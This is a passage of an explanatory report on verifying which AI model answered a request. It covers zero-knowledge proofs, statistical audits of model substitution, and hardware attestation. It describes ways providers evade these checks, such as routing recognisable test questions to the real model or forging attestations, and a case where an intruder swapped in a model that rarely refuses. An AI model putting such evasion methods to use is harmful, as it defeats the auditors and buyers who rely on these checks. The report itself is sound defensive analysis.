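The left side has a fraction for each lookup, and the right side has one for each table entry, multiplied by the number of times the run used it. The verifier tests the equation at a random Z. If the provider had used 9, which isn't in the table, nothing on the right could cancel 1/(Z − 9), and the two sides would differ at almost every Z. (For pairs, the prover first combines input and output into one number with a random multiplier.)

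A provider that used the forbidden 9 exactly p times would add p/(Z − 9) to the left side, but p is zero in the field, so the cheating would go undetected. Sable's longest test makes about 700 billion lookups, over 300 times p, so Solberg splits them into batches of about a billion, which is less than p.

Lookups offer no saving like the one for matrices, where checking takes n² steps and computing takes n³. Each exponential needs its own lookup, and the provider must also commit to the numbers that go into it and come out of it. Attention involves a huge number of exponentials, because it scores every token against every earlier one. Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers with 40 attention heads each, so a text of 4,096 tokens needs

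64 × 40 × 4,096²/2 ≈ 21 billion exponentials

and a text twice as long needs four times as many.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proofs about training, reports proving times for a 512-token run on four models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters. The linear projections and other weight matrices take 4 to 6 seconds in total, while softmax takes 56% to 64% of the total proving time. *NanoZK* (2026), which proves a model layer by layer, also identifies attention as the bottleneck.

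### From GPT-2 to models with hundreds of billions of parameters

*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proved a run of GPT-2, a 2019 model with at most 1.5 billion parameters, in under 25 seconds. According to *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026), zkGPT was a partial implementation that covered only a single token. DeepProve proves every token of an answer, at about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, an open Google model. Checking takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. With the work spread over several machines, DeepProve reaches 1,855 tokens a minute.

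Much of the recent speed-up comes from proving a whole text at once. A model writes one token at a time, but each token depends only on earlier ones, so a provider with the finished text can run all of it through the model in a single pass and prove that pass. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) used this method to cut the proving time for GPT-2 to 0.40 seconds a token over a 512-token transcript, and checking the transcript's proof takes 0.42 seconds. It also proved a complete run of a coding assistant, including its tool use, in 99.74 seconds.

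Anthropic released its prover, FlashProve, on November 2. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) presents it as a way to detect a routing service that secretly substitutes another model, or an attacker who tampers with the output. The test model was Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for any one token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that on one H100 graphics processor with 24 CPU cores, FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second, and the proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB. The only earlier proof of this model took 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026).

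| System | Model and conditions | Tokens proved per second | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 2.9 | 1 to 3.7 s |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 1.4 | 1 to 3.7 s |
| zkAgent | GPT-2, 512 tokens | 2.5 | 0.42 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 1,024 tokens, one H100 | 110 | 17 to 21 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens, one RTX PRO 6000 | 44 | 19 s |

Speeds like these depend heavily on the test. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) ran DeepProve's prover on the smallest GPT-2 with 32 CPU threads and 16 tokens of text. Proving took 104 seconds, or about 9 tokens a minute. Increasing the text from 4 tokens to 32 multiplied the time by about 1.8, so short texts take much longer per token.

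FlashProve's rate of 110 tokens a second counts the tokens that the model reads, and FlashProve reaches it by proving 24 requests together. A single request takes 58.8 seconds, according to *Maverick*. Solberg adds that by default a FlashProve proof checks only one token of output, the one that follows the 1,024-token window. At 110 tokens a second, each window takes about 9 seconds of GPU time, so proving each token of a 200-token answer this way would take about half an hour. An optional setting checks all the tokens of a finished reply at once, but it applies a looser test than whether each token was the model's first choice.

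Sable checks every token, the point at which the answer stops, and any random choices along the way. Its 4,096-token proof takes 92.5 seconds, costs about 6.4 cents in computing, and fills 135 MiB. A buyer asking about a vacuum cleaner is unlikely to wait that long and download a file that size. Solberg describes the current version as a tool for auditors.

Proving is still far slower than running the model. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove tokens as its own serving software takes to compute them. FlashProve needs about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary serving, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Attestation by a chip adds only a few percent overhead, so a provider could attest every answer but would probably prove only a sample.

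Proofs have been tested on models as large as the large open ones, but not under typical use. A shop's system prompt, a product page and a few reviews can together exceed FlashProve's 1,024 tokens. Sable goes up to 16,384, where attention already makes up about half of the work. None of these tests covers the models behind the most popular assistants, whose developers don't publish their sizes.

### The proved model and the served model

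A proof requires each step to have one exact answer, which isn't the case when AI models are served in the ordinary way. Models normally run on floating-point numbers, which the processor rounds after every operation, so the result depends on the order of the additions. That order can change with the number of customers the machine is serving at once. If a tiny difference in the result changes one token, every later token may change.

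Provers therefore replace the model with a quantised version that uses only whole numbers and has an exact rule for every rounding. The numbers must also stay small enough not to wrap round at p. If p were 7, 12 would wrap round to 5, so a provider could pass off 5 as the product of 3 and 4. Solberg proves a bound for each step to show that nothing wraps round.

The whole-number model does not always produce the same output as the original. On passages from Wikipedia, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the ordinary 16-bit model 86.3% of the time. FlashProve's version of Llama 4 Maverick differs from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. With differences this frequent, the two versions will soon write different sentences, but the whole-number model's sentences are not necessarily worse. Sable's versions of two newer Qwen3 models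 score within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a general knowledge test and a school mathematics test.

An exact proof matches the text on the buyer's screen only if the provider serves customers the whole-number version. A certifier should then test that version too, since the original's test results may not apply to it exactly.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A commitment to a model's weights doesn't reveal what the weights are. The shop could train a small model to praise every product, commit to it, and attach a valid proof to each answer. The buyer needs to know that the commitment belongs to a model someone has examined. A summary of the *AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes this as a useful application that would let a user or auditor check whether the running model is the one outside evaluators tested.

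For an open model, anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from the published files. Solberg has a public registry list this commitment and a hash of everything in F other than the weights, including the lookup tables. The provider must never supply these values, because a provider that chooses the tables can change what the model does without changing the weights.

For a secret model, the certifier has to see the weights and sign the commitment. FlashProve's commitment hides the weights for only about 16 million requests. A busy provider would then need a new commitment, and someone would have to vouch that it contains the same weights.

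The proof also covers one particular input. In Sable, the verifier must have the full text that the model received, including any system prompt, and the check fails if the beginning of that text is hidden. A shop that wanted to keep its prompt secret would need a different kind of proof about the hidden text. A valid proof does not show that the documents the model read, or the answer it gave, are true. zkAgent extends the proof to tools by showing that a tool's output came from a genuine connection to a website or from a correct run of a program. This prevents a provider from making up a test result, but the proof would still pass if a website published a wrong one.

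A missing proof can also be ambiguous. On some inputs, a number in Sable's computation leaves its permitted range, which makes a proof impossible. If the weights are open, a client can rerun the model to check whether this happened, but a provider with secret weights could falsely claim it did to excuse a missing proof.

### What the buyer has to trust

*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao et al., 2025) says that a TEE's security depends on trust in the hardware vendor and the platform, while a proof's security depends on cryptographic assumptions. In Sable and FlashProve, the main assumption is that nobody can break a hash function. A thief who extracts a chip's signing key can sign false statements about what the chip ran. These proofs have no such key, and even a thief who stole all the provider's secrets couldn't prove that the weights gave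 an answer they didn't give.

Some other proof systems start from a secret. Groth16, a widely used one, needs a setup for each set of equations, and anyone who keeps the random numbers from that setup can forge proofs. The buyer therefore has to trust whoever ran the setup to have destroyed those numbers.

A TEE can hide the question from the company that runs the machine, but these proofs can't, because the provider has to process the question itself to prove the answer.

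A missing equation or a bug in the checking program could also let a false claim through, however strong the mathematics. Anthropic's team used Claude to help build FlashProve, and because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, they proved the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero knowledge in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. They also wrote a slower second verifier in Lean, which agreed with the fast one on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system, and that someone still has to read the Lean statements by hand to check.

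## Checking a provider by recomputing or testing its answers

Some providers sell access to one AI model but answer with another. Chip signatures and proofs could expose this, but only if the provider agrees to produce them. Customers and auditors can recompute some of the answers or test them statistically, often with little or no help from the provider.

### Evidence that providers swap models

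The most detailed audit, *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), examined "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 cheaply or in countries where the developers don't sell them. The team searched the code behind papers from two 2024 conferences for resellers' web addresses, then searched GitHub for other projects that used those addresses. They found 17 services in the code of 187 papers.

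The team then tested three of the services, with eight models each. A tool called LLMmap sent each of these 24 endpoints a set of questions and compared the replies with those of known models. For 11 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match was not the advertised model. At two services, the replies from the model sold as "GPT-5" most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

On test endpoints where the team knew the true model, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of the honest cases and missed 5% of the substitutions. With a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce about one mismatch, not 11. However, four of the 11 mismatches pointed to a newer or larger model than the advertised one, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A provider has little to gain from such a substitution, so some mismatches may have another cause.

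Passing the identity test doesn't guarantee the same quality either. Gemini-2.5-flash passed at all three services, yet it answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% through Google's official service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers cut the model's reasoning time to save money. The audit ran from September to December 2025, and resellers can change suppliers at any time.

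Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) also found silent substitutions among 10 commercial gateways, which offer many developers' models through one interface (*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*). *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's open Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the published weights.

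### Why a rerun gives different text

One check is to run the advertised model on the same question and compare the texts. Cai and colleagues tried this with two small open models, always choosing the highest-scoring next token to remove randomness. Over 100 questions, no commercial provider's text exactly matched their own.

The cause is the rounding that also complicates proofs, which makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. If a computer keeps three significant digits, for example, then

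(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101

because in the first line each sum rounds back down to 100. Real processors keep more digits but have the same problem.

The order of additions depends on the number of customers, not on chance. A server handles customers' requests as a batch, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* repeats one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and gets results that are identical to the last bit. When two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digit is enough to change the text. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite a test in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt produced 80 different texts, again with no random choices.

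Software can avoid this by adding numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes such a mode for SGLang. A checker with the same chips and software as the provider could then compare texts. But providers use different chips and often their own software, so a checker usually needs a test that tolerates rounding differences and still detects a different model.

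### Recomputing an answer with a shared seed

A language model gives every possible next token a score. Common serving software then adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random seed determines these numbers, so anyone with the same seed can reproduce them. Token-DiFR, the main method in *DiFR*, relies on this.

1. The provider answers a question using an agreed seed.
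2. The checker runs a trusted copy of the model over the question and the provider's finished answer. One pass gives the scores at every position.
3. At each position, the checker adds the seeded random numbers and finds the token it would have picked.
4. It computes how far the provider's token falls short:

divergence = total for the checker's token − total for the provider's token

Suppose the checker's totals are 5.2 for "decent", 5.1 for "good" and 1.2 for "superb". If the provider wrote "decent", the divergence is 0. If it wrote "good", the divergence is 0.1, which rounding might explain. If it wrote "superb", the divergence is 4.0, which is much harder to explain by rounding. Since the checker always continues from the provider's text, one mismatch doesn't invalidate the rest of the comparison.

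With an honest provider, over 98% of tokens match. The checker caps extreme divergences, averages the rest over many tokens, and compares the result with honest runs on several kinds of hardware.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether this catches quantisation, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits to save memory and computation. The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models. Each figure is the probability that a random batch of tokens from a quantised model looks more suspicious than a random honest batch, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

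| Tokens checked | Weights cut to 4 bits | Only the attention memory cut to 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.707 | 0.593 |
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.832 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.922 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.979 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Detection takes hundreds of tokens because a slightly degraded model usually picks the same token as the original. A small change in temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice is, was even harder to detect on this model. At 10,000 tokens, the figure was only 0.77.

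Without the seed, a checker can only measure how likely the provider's tokens are on average. Karvonen and colleagues defeated that test by adjusting a quantised model's temperature until the average looked right. With a known seed, there is one expected token at each position, so adjusting the temperature no longer works. A shared seed also makes it harder for a shop to keep rerunning its adviser to get an answer the shop likes, if the shop can't choose the seed.

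The checker needs the weights, the seed, the provider's sampling method and the full prompt. At temperature zero it doesn't need the seed, because the model always picks the top-scoring token. Karvonen and colleagues used this setting to test five public providers of Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. Two gave results consistent with what they advertised. The other three diverged more, but two of them used an older prompt format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. A buyer who didn't know a shop's system prompt would have the same difficulty interpreting a divergence. A dishonest provider could also pass this test by serving the real model only at temperature zero.

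Activation-DiFR compares the model's internal numbers instead of its words. For each token, the provider uses an agreed random matrix to compress thousands of these numbers into a few, and sends them with the answer. The checker recomputes the compressed numbers and measures how far they are from the provider's. This method needs no sampling seed, and it detects 4-bit weights from two tokens as accurately as Token-DiFR does from 300.

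However, it doesn't show that the model wrote the text. A shop could write "Highly recommended" by hand, run the certified model over those words, and send valid internal numbers. This takes as much computing as using the model honestly, so a provider can't save money this way. But the shop wants to sell vacuum cleaners, and the extra computing may be worth the money. Token-DiFR would be more likely to catch the handwritten text, since the model would probably have produced different words.

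### Checking a few answers at random

An auditor doesn't have to check every answer. If a provider substitutes a share s of its answers and the auditor checks k of them at random, then

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − s)^k

For example, if the provider substitutes 5% of answers and the auditor checks 59, the chance of finding at least one substitute is 1 − 0.95^59, or about 95%. This is true whether the service gives ten thousand answers a day or a billion. But if the provider substitutes only one answer in 10,000, an auditor who checks 59 has a 0.6% chance of finding one.

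This assumes that the auditor always recognises a substituted answer. If it does so only with probability d, the formula becomes

1 − (1 − sd)^k

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses this principle to audit secret models. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights and, with every answer, commits to a record of the token scores behind it. The auditor poses as an ordinary customer, waits for the answer, then reveals itself and demands a proof of how far those scores are from the ones the committed model gives at full precision. By then the provider has already committed to its record, so it can't switch to better behaviour.

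The audit detected 42% to 99% of answers from a smaller substitute model, depending on the model and the type of question, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of answers from an 8-bit quantised model. Even low detection rates can be enough to catch a cheating provider over many checks. If a provider cheats on 10% of answers and the auditor detects 1% of those, each check has a 0.1% chance of catching the provider, and about 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of catching it at least once.

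To avoid condemning an honest provider, Guo and colleagues would act only if four or more of a day's 3,000 audits were flagged. That threshold would catch this cheat on at least 30% of days, which gives about a 97% chance of catching it within ten days.

Keeping the records slows the service by 1% or less. In the prototype, a program in an Intel TEE produces the proof, which takes 400 to 900 times as long as producing the original answer. This is practical for a few thousand audits among billions of answers, but the buyer still has to trust the chip maker. A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for that trust, but it would take more computation.

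Guo and colleagues also assume that the provider can't tell auditors from customers, that it cheats on at least 10% of answers, and that it won't use extra computing to help a substitute pass the audit. The last two assumptions fit a provider that wants to cut costs better than they fit a shop that wants to change a few valuable recommendations.

### Statistical tests from outside

Black-box tests use only what any customer can see. Cai and colleagues tried several and found most of them easy to defeat. Asking a model its name fails if the provider's system prompt supplies a false one. Text classifiers distinguished a quantised model from the original with about 50% accuracy, no better than chance. Quantisation also hardly changed scores on standard exams, and a provider that recognises exam questions can send them to the original model.

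A more careful approach, model equality testing, collects many answers from the provider and from a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets could come from the same distribution. It can miss a provider that mixes models. When an 8-bit version supplied 20% of the answers, the test flagged the provider about 5% of the time, the same rate at which it is designed to flag an honest provider.

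*API-TAIL* (2026) shows that substitution at low rates can be detected from the visible text alone, at least for models with public weights. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal for proofs about commercial services, had described it as undetectable. *API-TAIL* measures how improbable each answer is under the advertised model. Honest providers use different temperatures and other settings, which shift this measure for all the answers together, so the method adjusts for that shift before counting the answers that still look unusual.

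With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents in fees, the test caught 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. It flagged honest providers at most 6.9% of the time. Two older tests caught nothing in the settings where the team compared them. But *API-TAIL* reports one case that the test missed completely, in which the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by the model's own developer.

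For secret models, an auditor can compare the provider's answers with those of a trusted official service. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, which asks for random numbers because each model's choices follow a different pattern. When a substitute supplied 30% of answers, IRIS detected it 85% of the time on average, counting only pairs of models it could tell apart well enough. IRIS can also estimate the share of answers that came from the substitute. But requests for random digits are easy to recognise, so a provider could route them to the real model.

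A cooperative provider could make its model easier to recognise. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, propose SUMMARK, in which a trusted auditor trains a small add-on that makes the model, when summarising its reasoning, favour words from a list only the auditor knows. The check covers only the summary, so the provider could still produce the answer with another model.

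### What passing a check says about one answer

| Method | What the auditor needs | What the provider must do | Output needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Weights, full prompt, sampling method | Share the seed, except at temperature zero | Hundreds to thousands of tokens |
| Activation-DiFR | Weights, full prompt | Send compressed internal numbers | 2 to 16 tokens in most tests |
| IMMACULATE | The published commitment | Keep records and prove audited answers | About 3,000 answers in the worked example |
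| API-TAIL | Weights | Nothing | About 200 answers |
| IRIS | A trusted service running the same model | Nothing | Many short answers; a trial run sets the number |

Random checks deter a provider that has something to lose. A provider that substitutes 5% of its answers saves a little on each substitution but has a 95% chance of being caught after 59 reliable checks. Random checks deter the shadow APIs less, because people with no verifiable identity run 15 of the 17, and an operator whose service loses its reputation can open another.

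This helps the buyer of the vacuum cleaner less. If an auditor checks 59 of the shop's answers and finds nothing wrong, the buyer can be 95% confident that the shop substitutes fewer than 5% of its answers. But the shop may still substitute an answer whenever a customer asks about an expensive product with a high return rate, and she may be asking about one.

She could ask someone to recheck the answer she received. If the answer is 100 tokens long, Token-DiFR has a good chance of detecting text from a very different model, but it may miss a lightly quantised version of the promised model. To be nearly certain about a single answer, the checker needs the weights, the seed, the full prompt, and the same chips and software as the provider, running in a mode that makes every rerun identical.

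## When attestations are forged, bypassed or misdirected

For the buyer of a vacuum cleaner, a chip's signature is the most practical evidence of where her answer came from, because it costs little and can cover one particular answer. It is useful only if answers from other pipelines rarely carry a valid signature. Since 2025, researchers have forged attestations and shown that a genuine one can describe the wrong machine. Intruders have also broken into services that advertise attestation.

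### Attacks on the hardware

In autumn 2025, several groups of researchers showed that a person with physical access to a server can defeat its TEE. The WireTap attack extracted attestation keys from SGX, Intel's older TEE, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Phala explains that anyone who holds such a key can make a malicious program look genuine. They no longer need a TEE, because a statement with the approved measurement and a valid signature will pass every check in the buyer's browser, whatever the shop is running.

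WireTap worked only on an older generation of servers. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue extended the attack to current servers with TEE.fail. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a report that TEE.fail takes three minutes and defeats the latest protections from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. The attacker needs physical access to the machine and control of its operating system.

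TEE.fail only reads the data that passes between the processor and its memory. DDRop, which researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed in September 2026, also interferes with it. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the attacker must already control the server's software and needs brief physical access to insert a circuit board that costs under $200 to build. On an up-to-date Intel TDX system, the researchers overwrote the launch measurement, so a virtual machine chosen by the attacker could pass as the approved one. They also read a victim virtual machine's private memory and switched a victim into debug mode, then restored the original data so the victim showed no sign of tampering. They demonstrated the memory reading and the debug switch only in TDX's default mode.

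Some attacks need no physical access. Schlüter and Shinde (2025), in *RMPocalypse*, broke AMD's SEV-SNP using only the software that runs the host machine, which the server's administrator controls. This let them forge attestations. AMD responded with firmware fixes.

### What the chip makers exclude

Intel's notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD takes the same position on SEV-SNP. Neither company claims that its TEEs resist someone who can attach equipment to the memory, so neither treats such an attack as a defect to repair.

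The exclusion is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company. The bank worries mostly about other customers on the same machine or an administrator working remotely, and neither can easily carry a circuit board into a guarded data centre. The cloud company could, but reading one customer's files that way would put its whole business at risk.

Schneier objects that secure enclaves, another name for TEEs, are supposed to protect against exactly this kind of physical access. His objection is stronger for an AI adviser than for the bank, because the sender of the report may own the machine. A shop with a server in its back room can work on it for as long as it likes, controls all its software, and profits from every bad cleaner it sells. If the shop makes $20 on each sale, ten extra sales would pay for DDRop's circuit board, though it would still need the skill to use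 it.

A shop without that skill might be able to pay someone who has it for signatures. If the buyer's browser accepts a statement from any genuine Intel processor, a key extracted from one processor can sign false statements for any number of shops.

The buyer therefore needs to know who has access to the machine, which an ordinary attestation doesn't show. Phala made the same point in its response to an attack on current servers, and promotes Proof-of-Cloud as a remedy. This scheme ties each server to a unique hardware identity and a verified data centre, so clients can refuse a machine that has moved. It would make cheating harder for a shop that rents its server, but the buyer would also have to trust whoever vouches for the data centre. Large clouds don't necessarily vouch for their own machines. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that in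 2025, Google Cloud's attestation for TDX and SEV-SNP machines turned out to contain no real endorsement from Google as the operator.

### Firmware updates and revocation

If the firmware has a flaw, the manufacturer can release a corrected version and verifiers can refuse attestations from the old one. If someone steals a key, the manufacturer can revoke it by adding its certificate to a list of certificates that verifiers should reject.

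An update can't easily fix a weakness in hardware design. DDRop exploits one that arose because Intel and AMD, to encrypt the very large memory of a cloud server, left out a guarantee that the processor always reads the latest data. After WireTap, Phala announced that it would move away from SGX and said that its cloud service didn't depend on SGX. Within weeks, TEE.fail demonstrated an attack on the newer TEEs that were supposed to replace it.

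Revocation works only if the manufacturer learns which key to revoke. A cloud company that finds a strange circuit board in one of its servers has good reason to report it, but a shop that extracted the key from its own processor has good reason not to, and its forged attestations look like genuine ones. If the manufacturer does discover the extraction, revoking the key prevents new forgeries but doesn't help past buyers determine which of their attestations were genuine.

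Verifiers also have to enforce the manufacturer's decisions, and some, like the prototype in *OpenPcc*, don't. Until early 2026, Phala left several checks to policies that its users wrote. After a researcher reported problems, Phala made the checks mandatory and tightened its default rules on firmware status. Strict rules cause downtime, because a service that rejects outdated firmware must take machines offline to update them. Phala (2026) scheduled a maintenance window for one such Intel update in the spring. If the shop owns the server, it decides when to install an update, and the buyer's only protection is software that rejects the old version.

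### Checking one machine and talking to another

Browsers connect to websites through TLS, the protocol behind the padlock icon. Attested TLS adds a signed statement from a TEE, so the client can check what software the server is running before sending it anything.

Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that an attestation may come from one machine while the client's data go to another. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker can divert a connection from a legitimate server to a compromised one without the client noticing. The client verifies a genuine TEE and then encrypts its data for the attacker's machine. The researchers tested seven methods of cryptographically tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this attack.

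The underlying problem is that the protocol checks the server's software but not its location. A large service may run the same approved program on hundreds of machines. They all have the same measurement, so the client can't use it to determine which machine it has reached. The flaw has a high severity rating and affects real products, including Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages with AI. An IETF working group is now adding formal verification, a mathematical analysis of whether a protocol does what it should, to its standards for attested connections.

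If a service attests only the connection, an attacker who diverts it could have an unapproved model answer the vacuum cleaner buyer's question, even though her browser has just checked an approved one. She is better protected if the attested program signs each answer, because she can then check the answer whichever machine delivered it. The attacker could still read her question, but couldn't produce a valid signature on a different answer.

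### Phala and NEAR AI

The incidents of November 2026 required no attack on a chip. The security company Dragos discovered the one at Phala by sending about two million prompts to AI providers between July and November. Each prompt contained a unique web link or password, so any use of it would show that someone had read the prompt. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), attackers had been stealing data from three providers for months, and none of them knew until Dragos told them.

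OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announces that the marketplace has removed three providers. It doesn't name them but links to an incident report by Phala. Miller says Phala was apparently one of the three and that the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode. Citing Phala's detailed report, he adds that the attack also involved the company's monitoring dashboard, which the TEE didn't protect. He thinks a properly used TEE should have stopped the attack. An open-source developer had already reported similar problems with bypass modes at Phala.

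In an earlier incident, on June 1, 2026, an attacker used a flaw in Phala's management software to change other customers' confidential virtual machines. Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) warns that the attacker may have read decrypted settings, and advises affected customers to replace their machines and the secrets stored on them. Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) says the company fixed the flaw, reversed every unauthorised change and banned the accounts involved.

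At NEAR AI, the flaw was in the code running inside the TEE. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says that an intruder exploited SGLang, the open-source program that runs the company's models, and gained control of one inference server. From there, the intruder reached other systems and took account details of about 100 users and data from 18 AI agents that were not running in a TEE. On November 8, the intruder could also have observed the requests the server was processing, including those in confidential mode.

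NEAR AI says that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host, but not from a vulnerability in the software inside the TEE. Miller agrees about the flaw in SGLang but puts more of the blame on NEAR AI. He reports that the company had never set a password for SGLang's administrative functions, and that a second flaw, in NEAR AI's own software, let an outsider reach them. NEAR AI's report mentions neither. Volunteer reviewers had noticed the missing password in August, but not the rest of the problem.

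A client that demanded a valid attestation from the server handling its request had some chance of noticing that a machine was in bypass mode. The same check would not have revealed the problem at NEAR AI, because the processor was genuine and the measurement matched the published code, which itself contained a serious mistake.

NEAR AI's report describes only stolen data, but someone who can run code beside a model may also be able to change its answers, and a measurement taken at startup would stay the same. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* reports that an intruder replaced a hosted model with a copy that hardly ever refused a request but scored the same on capability tests.

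A professional audit can catch some of these mistakes in time. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a pre-launch audit that found several vulnerabilities that undermined the privacy of Meta's system, all of which Meta fixed. The auditors warn that any input the hardware doesn't measure, and any check the developers forget, can become a vulnerability.

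### How much doubt the shop can afford

Attestation still has some value despite these problems. A buyer might reasonably think that a valid attestation is usually but not always right, and would then have to judge how much that doubt weakens a recommendation.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) models this kind of doubt. A sender publicly announces a reporting rule and hands it to an institution, such as a statistics office. With probability χ, the report follows the rule. Otherwise the sender, who knows the state, chooses whatever report suits it. The receiver sees the report but can't tell whether the sender chose it.

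In the running example, the institution is the attestation system and the rule is the certified policy. The remaining probability, 1 − χ, covers every failure the buyer can't see, such as a forged statement, a diverted connection to a service that doesn't sign its answers, or a takeover of the approved code. It doesn't cover a missing or invalid signature, because the buyer can see that and disregard the answer. Nobody has measured χ for a real service, and it is probably much lower for a server in the shop's back room than for one in a guarded data centre.

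The buyer can't tell a forged attestation from a broken promise, so the arithmetic is the same as for a shop that sometimes ignores its own rule. When the certified policy doesn't govern the report, the shop recommends everything, and χ must be at least 4/7, or about 57%, before it sells anything. Above that point, the certified policy recommends every good product and a share y of the bad ones, which the shop chooses so that 3/7 of bad products get a recommendation in all:

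χy + (1 − χ) = 3/7, or y = 1 − 4/(7χ)

| χ | Bad products the certified policy recommends | Bad products recommended in all | Buyer's belief after a recommendation | Products sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 0.50 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 29% | 43% | 0.50 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 5% | 43% | 0.50 | 60% |
| 4/7 (about 0.571) | 0% | 43% | 0.50 | 60% |
| 0.56 | 0% | 44% | 0.49 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 60% | 0.42 | 0% |

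Sales fall from 60% to nothing at the threshold because the shop can no longer compensate for extra forgeries. Above 4/7, it offsets each one by having the certified policy recommend fewer bad products, which keeps the buyer's belief at 0.5. At 4/7, the policy already recommends no bad products, so any further forgery pushes her belief below 0.5. Because she can't tell which recommendations are forged, she stops following all of them. The shop would promise to forge less often, but nothing would bind it to that promise.

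Different wording wouldn't help. Take 1,000 products, 300 good and 700 bad, and let χ be 0.5. The shop can then write the reports on 350 of the bad products. If any wording led to a sale, the shop would use such wording in all 350 reports. At most 300 good products could share those wordings, so at least one wording would appear on more bad products than good ones. A buyer who read it would put the chance that the product is good below 0.5, and she wouldn't buy. No wording can therefore lead to a sale at this level of χ.

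Lipnowski and colleagues call such a drop a collapse of trust. They show that when there are finitely many states and actions, and the sender benefits at all from commitment, a collapse occurs at some level of credibility for some prior beliefs. In practice, the drop would probably be less sharp than in the table, because the most cautious buyers would stop buying first and the others would follow as χ fell further.

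The table also suggests that a shop would pay for better attestation only until buyers trust it just enough to buy. Raising χ from 0.5 to 0.6 takes the shop from no sales to 600 per 1,000 products. Raising it from 0.6 to 1 brings no further sales, so the shop has no reason to pay for a guarded data centre or faster firmware updates beyond that point. Buyers gain nothing from the second increase either. The shop uses the extra credibility to recommend more bad products through the certified policy, and the total share of bad products it recommends stays at 3/7.

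The analysis so far assumes that failures are equally likely for good and bad products. The model also allows χ to depend on the state, which fits a shop that can choose when to forge. The shop doesn't need to forge reports on good products, because the certified policy already recommends them. If it forges only for bad products, it can do so for at most 3/7 of them, or 30% of all products, before buyers stop trusting recommendations. The overall share of genuine reports must then be at least 70%, not 57%. An auditor who found that 65% of a random sample was genuine might conclude that the shop had met the 57% threshold, but half of its reports on bad products would be forged, which is more than the 3/7 limit.

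More doubt can even help the receiver, a result that Lipnowski and colleagues call productive mistrust. This requires the receiver to have more than two actions. Suppose an office manager can buy zero, one or two cleaners. Half of all products are good. She buys one cleaner if the probability that the product is good is at least 0.25, and two if it is at least 0.75. The shop wants to sell as many as it can.

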